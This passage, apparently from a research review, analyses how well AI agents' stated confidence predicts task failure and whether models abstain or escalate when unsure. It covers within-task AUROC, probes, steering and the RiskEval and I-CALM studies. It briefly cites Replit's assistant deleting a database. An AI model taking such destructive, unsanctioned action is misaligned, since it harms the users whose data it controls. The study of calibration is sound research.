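| 6 | Searched for a Nobel laureate among former pupils of Mfantsipim School | 90% |
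| 7 | Confirmed Bartels as the answer | 95% |

Bartels was the right answer. The agent's ratings of 70% and 65% were for a search it then abandoned. If it had asked for help whenever its confidence fell below 60%, it would have interrupted someone at step 4, just before it found the right person.

Li and colleagues detected switches by searching for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one in 86.8% of BrowseComp attempts, 69.7% of BrowseComp-zh attempts and 36.9% of attempts at Humanity's Last Exam. BrowseComp attempts averaged 8.5 switches. In a hand-checked sample, the detector missed about a quarter of the steps with a switch, so the true figures are probably higher.

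Confidence became more informative after the last switch, as expected if switching breaks the link between early confidence and the outcome. In the five steps before that switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after the switch, it was between 0.3 and 0.5. Hard questions might cause both more switching and less informative confidence, so the researchers also grouped GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions by how many of the eight attempts succeeded. Between the step before the last switch and five steps after it, the AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

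This supports the explanation but doesn't rule out another. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end, when the agent has gathered more evidence whether or not it changed direction. Comparing attempts with and without switches at the same distance from the end could separate these effects, but Li and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The wording of the confidence prompt may also contribute. In the main prompt, the researchers asked how likely the next step was to turn up something useful. With Qwen3.5-122B, they also tried two versions that asked for the chance that continuing along the current path would lead to the right answer, and they saw the same late jump. None of the three prompts covered the chance of solving the task if the agent were free to change direction. An agent on a failing path could correctly give that path a low chance and still have a good chance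 of answering the question. Whether models can estimate their chance of success any better when they are free to change direction is untested in this setting.

Li and colleagues also tested agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, where agents switch less often. Half of the attempts contained a switch, and the average was 2.1 per attempt. Halfway through, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 for Qwen3.5-27B, 0.72 for GLM-4.7 and 0.78 for Qwen3.5-122B, all higher than for the same models in web research. The researchers suggest that commands commit the agent to its path because they change files, whereas searches don't. No experiment has tested this directly, for instance by making it easy for a coding agent to undo its changes, and command-line tasks differ from web research in many other ways.

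### Intervening midway or retrying at the end

Li and colleagues compared two existing ways of acting on low confidence. In AUQ, the agent pauses to reflect and make a new plan whenever its confidence falls below 80%. In BrowseConf-Neg, the agent finishes its attempt and, if its final confidence is below 90%, starts again from scratch with the information that its previous answer was probably wrong. It can make up to ten attempts.

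Retrying after a run ended produced more correct answers for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three benchmarks. Accuracy also kept rising with the number of attempts allowed.

The two methods differ in remedy as well as timing, so a fresh start may work better than reflection. Restarting midway on low confidence, or restarting finished attempts at random, would help show how much of the benefit comes from waiting for the final rating. Neither method hands anything to a person. Waiting is safe here only because a web search does no damage, whereas Replit's assistant would have given its final confidence after it had deleted the database.

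The record of an attempt can contain warning signs that the agent's own confidence ratings don't reflect. In a small test on BrowseComp, Li and colleagues had another model, GLM-5.1, monitor GLM-4.7's attempts in progress for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. At the last step, GLM-4.7's confidence did better, with 0.93 compared with the monitor's 0.81. But repeated failed searches may only mean that the question is hard. A monitor could reach 0.68 by recognising hard questions, even if it couldn't tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same question.

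### A hard task or a failing attempt

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software tasks from Django, a web framework. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose that, without using any information about the agent's actions, a predictor gives every attempt at the first task a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the second a 10% chance.

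There are ten successes and ten failures, which make 100 pairs of one success and one failure. In 81 pairs, the success is on the easy task and the failure on the hard one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair it is the other way round, and the predictor gets it wrong. The other 18 pairs compare attempts at the same task, so they are ties and add 9. The ordinary AUROC over all the pairs, often called the pooled AUROC, is

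$$\frac{81 + 9}{100} = 0.90.$$

The between-task AUROC uses only pairs from different tasks and is 81/82, or 0.99. The within-task AUROC uses only pairs from the same task and is 9/18, or 0.50. This predictor is excellent at recognising the hard task and no better than guessing at recognising a failing attempt. If $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same task, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = w \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-w) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

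In the example, $w$ is 0.18, but it is far smaller on a benchmark with hundreds or thousands of tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that it was below 0.0007 in all the main collections of attempts they analysed. If a monitor there improved from chance to perfect at ranking attempts within each task, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.001, as long as its ranking between tasks stayed the same. A high pooled score is therefore almost no evidence that a monitor can recognise a failing attempt.

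(When several models attempted the tasks, they treated each combination of model and task as a separate unit, so that a weak model's failures didn't count as signs of a failing attempt.)

The largest collection contains 80,036 coding attempts by three Llama 3 models. A table of past failure rates, which contains no information about the current attempt, predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.95. The researchers also trained predictors on what happened in each attempt, including error messages, repetition and the length of the agent's messages.

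| Turns the predictor had seen | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The within-task AUROC also rose among attempts that lasted at least ten turns, from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, so the loss of short attempts from the later rows doesn't explain the rise. In a separate collection of 67,074 attempts by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth, while the pooled AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.67.

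Failing attempts may be easier to recognise when the agent is weak. Across 17 models in a third collection, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Each model's figure is very noisy because the collection has only about 1,000 same-task pairs, fewer than 60 per model on average. The trend across models is statistically significant, but the models differ in more than ability. If the trend holds, a monitor that works on a weak agent may not work on its stronger successor.

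None of these predictors used the agent's stated confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* measured that confidence for an untrained 7-billion-parameter agent in a simulated household. Early in the task, the confidence had an AUROC of 0.83 between tasks and 0.61 within them. Li and colleagues had eight attempts per question but don't report a within-task AUROC, so an unknown part of their 0.85 at the last step comes from recognising hard questions. Probably not all of it does, since confidence after the last switch was still informative among questions of roughly similar difficulty.

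Recognising hard tasks is valuable for escalation even without signals from within the task. Suppose again that asking carries a penalty of 1 and a wrong action a penalty of 4, so an agent should ask when its chance of success is below 75%. An agent that knew only the success rates of the two Django tasks would do the first task itself and ask about the second. Over the 20 attempts, its penalties would total 14, with 4 from the single failure on the first task and 10 from the ten questions about the second. The total would be 20 if it always asked, 40 if it never asked, and 10 if it asked only about the ten attempts that would fail. Most of the benefit is therefore available before the agent starts. Within-task signals matter for the rest, such as the one attempt in ten that fails on the easy task.

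Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found something similar when they replayed recorded attempts under a fixed token budget. With 2 million tokens, the agent solved 162 tasks when they were chosen by likely difficulty and token use, compared with 53 when it took them in order. In a second collection, also stopping attempts that looked likely to fail gave no improvement over choosing tasks well. Their simulations suggest that stopping would help only with a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. That requirement doesn't apply directly to asking for help, because stopping an attempt discards its work, while an agent that asks a question can continue. A less accurate predictor might therefore still be useful for deciding when to ask.

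### Reading success from activations

A model might carry information about its chances that never reaches its stated confidence. Researchers look for this with probes. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. To train one, researchers record the activations from many attempts, label each attempt as a success or a failure, and fit the weights $v$ and the constant $b$ in

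$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v \cdot h + b)}},$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and $\hat p$ is the estimated chance of success. They then test the probe on attempts that they didn't use for training. If it does well, something in the activations goes along with success. That could be a sign that the attempt is going well, but it could equally be the name of a project whose tasks tend to be easy.

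In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested two kinds of probe on three small coding models with up to 14 billion parameters. The agents worked on command-line, database and Python tasks, with at most ten turns per task. The first probe, called the action probe, averages the final-layer activations from the end of each action over the attempt, compresses them to 64 numbers and estimates the chance of success. The second uses 28 measures of how the activations change between steps.

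The researchers compared these probes with two baselines that use only token probabilities. One is the average probability of the tokens the agent wrote. The other, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, uses 48 features that describe how those probabilities change during the attempt. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the three models.

| Tasks | Average token probability | Pattern of token probabilities | Movement of activations | Action probe |
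|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Database | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Python | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The action probe beat the stronger baseline in eight of the nine combinations of model and task type. On average, the movement of the activations was no more informative than the pattern of token probabilities. No baseline used stated confidence, so the results don't show that the activations contain more information than the agent could have given if asked.

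Mammen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains remain after controlling for task difficulty. Their agents always chose the most probable next token, so each task in effect had one attempt, and successes and failures on the same task could not be compared. They also do not report a probe that reads the activations before the agent's first action, which would have shown how much of the score comes from the task alone. They scored finished attempts. They point out that a probe could run during the work with almost no extra computation, but one trained on averages over whole attempts might do worse after only one or two actions.

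Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether a model's hidden states predict which attempts at a task will fail. They used two models that had each attempted 500 SWE-bench tasks ten times, and probed the activations after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.51 for both models, where 0.5 is chance, although the software project could be identified from the activations almost perfectly. The probe scored 1.0 when the researchers added a feature that revealed the outcome, so the method could detect a signal. For one of the models, the data rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weaker signal.

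These results don't refute those of Mammen and colleagues, because the models and tasks were different. The probes also used at most ten turns, and a signal might appear later. On the same model's attempts, a predictor using features of the agent's behaviour was also near chance early on, but reached a within-task AUROC of 0.66 when given the whole attempt.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) examined more directly when attempts at mathematical reasoning fail. They repeatedly restarted a model from different points in its wrong solutions to find the failure step, after which it almost never recovered. A probe trained on final answers distinguished correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used features of the text. But no single probe located the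 failure step more accurately than a rule that used only the length of the solution. For the larger of the two models, the probe rated 81% of the solutions ruined by a single step as at least 50% likely to be correct, even when applied to the full solution. The models worked without tools, so an agent that receives error messages might give clearer signs of failure.

### Why confidence at the end is informative in some studies

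Final confidence had an AUROC of 0.85 in web research, but the models that reviewed finished patches for Kaddour and colleagues scored only 0.51 to 0.58. The accept-or-reject verdicts that Cuadron and Gupta collected were no better. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that models giving very short answers when reviewing hardware code reported near-certain confidence but were wrong a sixth to a third of the time. One model, Gemma 4, gave full confidence on 224 of 228 modules. If it was wrong on at least a sixth of the modules, its AUROC was at most about 0.55, because nearly all its ratings were tied.

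The evidence available at the end of a task is a more likely explanation for this difference than whether the task is web research or code, because the agents on Terminal-Bench had final AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87. In web research, an agent can compare its answer with each clue in the question, and a failed search may leave it with no answer that fits. On Terminal-Bench, the agent sees the output of its commands. The patch reviewers, however, couldn't run the tests, and a wrong patch can look as complete as a right one. Researchers could test this explanation by asking the same agent to rate the same patches with and without permission to run code, but none of these studies did so.

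How much of the work the rater sees could also matter. In web research and on Terminal-Bench, the agents rated their own work with its whole history in view, while the patch reviewers saw a finished product. No experiment has isolated this difference either, and rating a finished product can't be enough to ensure accuracy. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested also rated their own finished attempts, partly on web research, and their overall AUROCs were only 0.54 to 0.75.

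Part of the gap comes from how the studies compare cases. Recognising hard requests could help predict failure in web research, but not in Cuadron and Gupta's paired test. Kaddour and colleagues also pooled different tasks but still found AUROCs close to 0.5, so pooling doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Why confidence falls in some studies and rises in others

The studies also disagree about how agents' confidence changes during a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked coding agents after every tool call to estimate their chance of success, and found that the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

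| Study | Who gave the rating | What the rating was about | What happened to average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | A separate instance of the model | Success of the whole attempt | Fell for all three models |
| Li and colleagues | The working agent | Usefulness of the next step | 77% halfway, 65% at the end |
| Barkan and colleagues | The working agent | Success within 70 tool calls | Rose for Claude Sonnet models, fell substantially only for GPT-4o |

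The raters' instructions may explain some of the disagreement. Kaddour and colleagues told raters to look for signs of confusion, which may have lowered the estimates, while an agent rating itself may treat each completed step as progress. The models also differed, as did the tasks, which came from SWE-bench Pro in Kaddour and colleagues' study and SWE-bench Verified in Barkan and colleagues' study. These explanations are guesses. Testing them would require changing one factor at a time, for example by having an agent and a separate copy of the same model rate the same unfinished attempts with the same prompt.

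A change in average confidence also doesn't determine whether confidence is useful for escalation. Barkan and colleagues found that the Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved and slowly on tasks they eventually failed. The AUROC of their confidence therefore improved at first, then dropped below its starting value as confidence on the failed tasks caught up. For those models, a rating from early in the task was a better guide to when to ask for help than one from shortly before the end.

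## Whether models act on their own confidence

An agent could have a useful estimate of its chance of success and still ignore it when deciding whether to act. Researchers test for this by measuring a model's confidence, giving it the option not to answer, and checking whether it declines more often when its confidence is low.

Three studies seem to disagree about whether models act on their own confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that models use their confidence to decide when to abstain. Wang and colleagues found that models kept answering even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward for a right one. Barkan and colleagues found that models chose coding jobs sensibly given their own estimates of success, but that those estimates were too high.

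### Abstaining on factual questions

Kumaran and colleagues took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and gave each one four possible answers. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek-V3 model and Qwen3-Next 80B in up to four phases.

In the first phase, each model had to pick one of the four answers. The researchers measured its confidence by the probability it gave that answer. These probabilities were far too high, so the researchers rescaled them using another 1,000 questions.

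The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain, to the same questions. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, and the sentence "It's better to be safe than sorry." Every question did have a correct answer, but GPT-4o abstained on 56.6%.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict abstention in the second phase from confidence $C$ in the first phase and the difficulty score $D$ of the question:

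$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)}}$$

The difficulty score was the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right with the options in different orders. Without this score in the regression, models that abstained because questions looked hard could appear to be using their own confidence. For GPT-4o, a 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and difficulty added almost nothing once confidence was in the regression. Confidence also had about ten times the effect of the question's topic or of how well Wikipedia covered it.

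The implicit threshold is the confidence at which a model abstains half the time. Setting the expression in brackets to zero gives

$$C_{50} = -\frac{\beta_0 + \beta_D D}{\beta_C}.$$

For GPT-4o, this threshold came to about 77%, but that figure is uncertain. It matches the published coefficients for the regression with all the control variables, while those for the regression with confidence alone give 56% (2.746/4.871). The controls have such small effects that adding them shouldn't move the threshold by 20 points, so one set of coefficients may contain a mistake.

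A model can use its confidence and still abstain on many questions it would have got right. GPT-4o abstained on more than half the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Assuming it would have got the same questions right in both phases, it abstained on 63% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right. The same calculation gives similar results for the other models.

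| Model | Implicit threshold | Abstained overall | Abstained when it would have been wrong | Abstained when it would have been right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 57% | 63% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74% | 82% | 87% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 68% | 44% | 53% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38% | 27% | 31% | 25% |

All four models show some tracking, but the gap between the last two columns is only 6 to 14 points. Suppose again that the penalty is 1 for abstaining and 4 for a wrong answer. Over 100 questions, GPT-4o's choices would give a total penalty of about 110. The total would be 145 if it answered everything, about 120 if it abstained on the same number of questions at random, and 100 if it always abstained.

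The tracking was so weak partly because GPT-4o's confidence was only moderately informative, with an AUROC of 0.75 on these questions, and partly because its abstentions followed that confidence loosely. The regression on confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 would mean that it predicted every abstention perfectly.

The models' stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for the token probabilities. For Gemma, it predicted abstention better than the token probabilities did. The researchers collected these ratings in a separate request after the first phase, in which they showed each model its answer and had it choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings were only slightly better than chance at identifying errors, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60.

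Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models also evaluate their answers in a way that the token probabilities don't capture. They may be right, but such an evaluation doesn't help with escalation if it has so little to do with whether the answer is correct. They also trained probes on Gemma's activations from just before it answered. The activations contained information about whether Gemma would later abstain that neither confidence measure captured, and the researchers could not identify what it was. It did not seem to be hidden knowledge of the right answer, because once they had accounted for both confidence measures, what the activations revealed about correctness predicted abstention no better than chance.

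The researchers also dropped Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis. It abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase, despite the cautious prompt, and so few abstentions are hard to model statistically. The results therefore describe models that were already willing to abstain.

### Steering Gemma's confidence

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't prove that one causes the other, so in the third phase Kumaran and colleagues tried to change Gemma's confidence directly, using activation steering. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations while the model processes a prompt.

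To make the vector, they chose 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it preferred its answer only slightly. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups did not differ in accuracy. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{high}} - \bar h_{\text{low}}$$

Adding $v$ should make Gemma act as if it were more confident, and subtracting it should do the opposite. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28% of 500 other questions. At the strongest settings, subtracting $v$ raised the abstention rate to 66.5% and adding it lowered the rate to 7.0%, averaged over the middle layers where steering worked best.

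This is strong evidence that the vector controls abstention. It is less clear whether the vector represents Gemma's confidence in being right. The researchers chose the two groups by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, and the average probability of abstaining was 12% in one group and 27% in the other. The vector may therefore partly represent a tendency to choose the fifth option, whatever the reason. A vector made from activations in the first phase, which had no fifth option, would help separate these explanations. Kumaran and colleagues used the second phase because researchers usually derive steering vectors in the same setting where they apply them.

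They also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate quantity. They attributed 67% of the steering effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But they measured confidence as the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Gemma always picked the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining had the highest probability. The analysis therefore comes close to showing only that steering changed Gemma's choices by changing their probabilities.

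Accuracy changed much less than abstention. At the setting with the most abstention, Gemma answered 33.5% of questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the setting with the least, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. If steering changed only whether Gemma answered, about 51% of the additional answers were right, so Gemma was only slightly more likely to be wrong on those questions than on the ones it answered at both settings.

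### Giving the model a threshold

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues told each model to rate its confidence silently and answer only if that confidence was above a threshold $T$. Otherwise, the model was to choose an option that meant consulting a better-informed model, which makes this phase a test of escalation. They varied $T$ from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. All four models escalated more as the threshold rose and less when their first-phase confidence was higher.

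They didn't follow the threshold exactly. For GPT-4o, the instructed threshold at which it escalated half the time was approximately

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6,$$

with both quantities in percent. At 80% confidence, this gives 46%. So when the prompt told GPT-4o to answer if it was more than 46% confident, it still escalated about half the questions on which its measured confidence was 80%. The corresponding thresholds at 80% confidence were 76% for DeepSeek, 67% for Qwen and 54% for Gemma. All four models were therefore more cautious at that level of confidence than the instruction required.

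The change from answering to escalating was also very gradual. At a given level of confidence, the threshold had to rise by about 86 points for GPT-4o's escalation rate to go from 20% to 80%. Measurement error probably explains some of this, because a noisy measure of confidence makes any decision rule look less sharp than it is.

Gemma's escalation rate depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt used for the other models, it escalated less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and about 34% above that. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases and used one that led Gemma to escalate every question at a threshold of 100%. From the original wording alone, they would have concluded that the threshold had little effect on Gemma.

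### Penalties that barely change abstention

Wang and colleagues gave models a penalty instead of a threshold. RiskEval uses the usual scoring rule for question answering, in which a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points and the optimal confidence threshold for answering is $\tau = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This threshold is about 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100, the highest used. The prompt includes the penalty, and the model can answer or write "ABSTAIN".

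They tested ten models on GSM8K, GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam. On all three, raising the penalty barely changed how often the models abstained, how confident they said they were, or how accurate they were. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

To compare each decision with the model's stated confidence $c$, the researchers define two measures. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model does what the optimal rule would do with that confidence:

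$$\text{PC} = P\big(\text{the model answers exactly when } c \ge \tau\big)$$

Regret is the expected score that the model gives up, by its own estimate, when it departs from the rule. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ makes it comparable across penalties:

$$\text{normalised regret} = \begin{cases} |c-\tau| & \text{if the decision departs from the rule} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the penalty is 10 and a model answers with a stated confidence of 0.67. The rule is to abstain when confidence is below 0.91, so the decision is inconsistent. The normalised regret is $0.91 - 0.67 = 0.24$, which corresponds to an expected loss of about 2.6 points.

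The table gives averages for three of the models on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. The last two columns compare the score each model earned with the score it would have earned if the researchers had applied the optimal rule to its stated confidence. Both scores are divided by $1+\lambda$.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Policy consistency | Normalised regret | Actual score | Score with the optimal rule |
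|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.084 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.159 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.025 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Qwen has the highest policy consistency and the lowest regret of the three models, but also the worst score. Both measures treat stated confidence as accurate, so a model that gives every wrong answer with high confidence still looks nearly consistent.

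Wang and colleagues conclude that models often estimate their own uncertainty accurately but fail to act on those estimates. On Humanity's Last Exam, the results give little support to the claim that these estimates are accurate. The ten models' calibration errors range from 0.47 to 0.85. Even with the optimal rule imposed at these penalties, all ten score below the zero they would get by always abstaining.

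A short derivation shows why this matters. If a model answers a share $a$ of the questions and gets a share $r$ of those right, its normalised score is

$$\frac{a\,[\,r - (1-r)\lambda\,]}{1+\lambda} = a\,(r - \tau).$$

The average is negative when accuracy on the answered questions is below the threshold. A negative average with the optimal rule means that the models' accuracy was generally too low on the questions where they stated enough confidence to justify an answer. Imposing the rule reduced their losses substantially, mainly by making them abstain more, but abstaining on every question would have been better still.

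(The same formula suggests that GPT-5 mini did sometimes abstain. Its confidence and calibration error imply that it got perhaps 10% to 25% of its answers right, so it would have scored at best about −0.66 by answering everything. Its actual score was −0.54.)

The GPQA results support the claim better. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 nano stated an average confidence of 0.68 with a calibration error of only 0.09, so its estimate of its overall chances was fairly accurate. At that confidence, each answer at a penalty of 10 would lose about 2.5 points on average. The model still answered almost every question and did what the rule required on only 0.5% of them.

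With the threshold above 0.9, the optimal rule would have raised GPT-5 nano's normalised score from −0.27 to 0 and GPT-5 mini's from −0.18 to 0.007. These scores are much better than the models achieved, but almost no better than always abstaining, because few answers were worth the risk. Averaged over all penalties, including small ones, GPT-5 mini scored 0.25 by its own decisions and would have scored 0.32 with the rule, so its confidence was clearly worth using.

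Following stated confidence doesn't always improve results. On GSM8K, GPT-5 nano stated an average confidence of 0.81 but got about 97% of answers right. Imposing the rule lowered its score slightly, because the model would have abstained on questions it could answer.

### Choosing which jobs to take

Barkan and colleagues tested decisions that models make before starting a task. They first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate how likely they were to succeed on 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, each requiring a single piece of code. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could rank the tasks better than chance. Newer Claude models were less overconfident and appeared to rank the tasks better, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

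In the main experiment on decisions, each model played a contractor and received nine job offers, one at a time. It could decline a job, or accept it and earn $1 for correct code or lose $1 for incorrect code. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success and then decided whether to accept. It could still see earlier offers, code and results. The researchers repeated this 512 times with different sequences.

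They built the sequences from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, so that each job had a 50% chance of being one the model could do. Declining every job therefore earned nothing, and so, on average, did accepting every job or choosing at random. A model that knew exactly which jobs it could do would earn an average of $0.50 per offer. In general, the expected profit per offer is

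$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\text{share of solvable jobs accepted} - \text{share of unsolvable jobs accepted}\big),$$

so the experiment rewards tracking directly. It may also make tracking easier than usual, because the jobs contain nothing between tasks that every model could do and tasks that none could.

Barkan and colleagues tested whether each model's decisions followed its confidence estimates by looking for a threshold above which it accepted jobs and below which it declined them. They let the threshold vary with the model's profits so far. A single threshold at each profit level correctly predicted nearly all of every model's decisions.

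They then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At the threshold probability $p$, a model with profits $w$ should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility $u$ must satisfy

$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w).$$

Suppose a model with no profits yet accepts jobs only when it estimates its chance of success at above 70%. If we set $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$, then $u(-1)$ is about −2.3, so the model acts as if losing a dollar were 2.3 times as bad as winning a dollar is good. All the models were risk-averse in this way at every level of profit.

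Barkan and colleagues describe the decisions as approximately rational, partly because every model's utility rose with its profits. But this second test could not have failed. Rearranging the equation gives

$$u(w+1)-u(w) = \frac{1-p}{p}\,\big[u(w)-u(w-1)\big].$$

If one step is positive, so is the next, for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1. The evidence for rationality therefore comes from how well the thresholds predict the decisions. That evidence is good but limited, because the researchers tested the thresholds on the same decisions they had used to fit them, and a low threshold would perfectly fit a model that accepted every job. The models also wrote the estimate and the decision on the same line, which makes it easy to keep the two consistent.

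### What models learn from failed jobs

Models reacted differently to their failures. GPT-4.1 accepted about as many jobs at the end as at the start and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer over time, and by the fifth offer it accepted about half, as a perfect forecaster would. Its profits rose, as did those of the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more because its estimates and its threshold were now in the same range, not because it ranked the jobs better. Its AUROC did not improve, and its average estimate of success fell only a little. If a model gives solvable jobs a 95% chance of success and unsolvable ones 80%, and accepts anything above 70%, it accepts every job despite ranking them correctly. With a threshold of 90%, it would accept only the solvable jobs and profit from the same ranking.

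This is encouraging for escalation, because a model with too low a threshold can improve its decisions without getting better at judging individual tasks. But not every model improved, and more capable models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4, for example, did worse than all the Sonnet models. After nine offers, every model still predicted success more than half the time, even though it could do only half the jobs.

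The prompt also strongly influenced the models' decisions. It told them to decline jobs they weren't confident about, and said that accepting a job and failing meant they had been overconfident and should be more careful. The experiment therefore shows that some models can correct their decisions when told how to interpret a failure, but not that they would do so without being told.

### Prompts that make abstention more selective

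Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to get models to abstain on the right questions through the prompt alone. Their prompt asks for a confidence rating, announces points for each outcome and adds five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. Answering is worthwhile when

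$$p - (1-p) > 0.4, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 0.7.$$

Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it guess. This shows whether each abstention avoided an error or withheld a right answer. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects.

| Method | Questions answered | Abstained when it would have been wrong | Abstained when it would have been right |
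|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for an answer | 97% | 5% | 1% |
| Permission to answer "I don't know" | 29% | 88% | 53% |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 64% | 19% |
| Fixed cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 66% | 18% |

With the I-CALM prompt, the gap between the last two columns is 44 points for GPT-5 mini, compared with the 10 points calculated above for GPT-4o. It seems unlikely that careless guesses after abstaining inflated this gap, because the figures imply that GPT-5 mini would have been wrong on about 55% of the questions with either the plain or the I-CALM prompt.

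The last row bears on whether models act on their confidence. The researchers ranked the answers by stated confidence and kept only the most confident ones, setting the cut-off to keep as many answers as the I-CALM prompt had produced. With GPT-5 mini, this cut-off did slightly better than letting the model decide which questions to answer. With the other two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, the I-CALM prompt did better than the cut-off.

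Simply allowing models to abstain had unpredictable effects. Gemini still answered 70% of the questions, while Llama answered only 0.2%. Zong and colleagues found that the points for abstaining had the strongest effect of the three parts of their prompt. Asking for a confidence rating helped keep models from abstaining on nearly every question.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

| Study | Task | What the prompt gave the model | Confidence measure | What changed |
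|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues, second phase | Multiple-choice facts | A warning to be careful | Token probabilities and a separate rating | Confidence, from question to question |
| Kumaran and colleagues, fourth phase | Multiple-choice facts | A threshold in percent | Token probabilities and a separate rating | The threshold |
| Wang and colleagues | Exam and mathematics questions | A penalty for wrong answers | Rating given with the answer | The penalty |
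| Barkan and colleagues | Short coding jobs | $1 gain or loss, and advice to decline if unsure | Rating given just before the decision | Confidence and experience of failure |

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate two questions. The first is whether a model abstains more when it is less confident, with the stakes held constant. The second is whether it requires more confidence when a mistake would have worse consequences. The second phase of Kumaran et al.'s study and the job experiment test only the first question, and RiskEval mainly tests the second. You et al. found that models consulted an expert more when they were less confident, but the same models hardly changed their confidence threshold when the value of consulting changed.

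That can't be the whole explanation, because the models in the fourth phase did respond to a changing threshold. But there the prompt stated the threshold, while in RiskEval a model had to work it out from the penalty. In the study by You and colleagues, models also chose much better when they received the expected scores instead of the figures needed to calculate them. The reasoning models that Wang and colleagues tested should be able to do the arithmetic without much trouble, but they may not have attempted it. Adding the threshold to the RiskEval prompt would be a simple test, but the researchers deliberately left it out to see whether models would adapt on their own.

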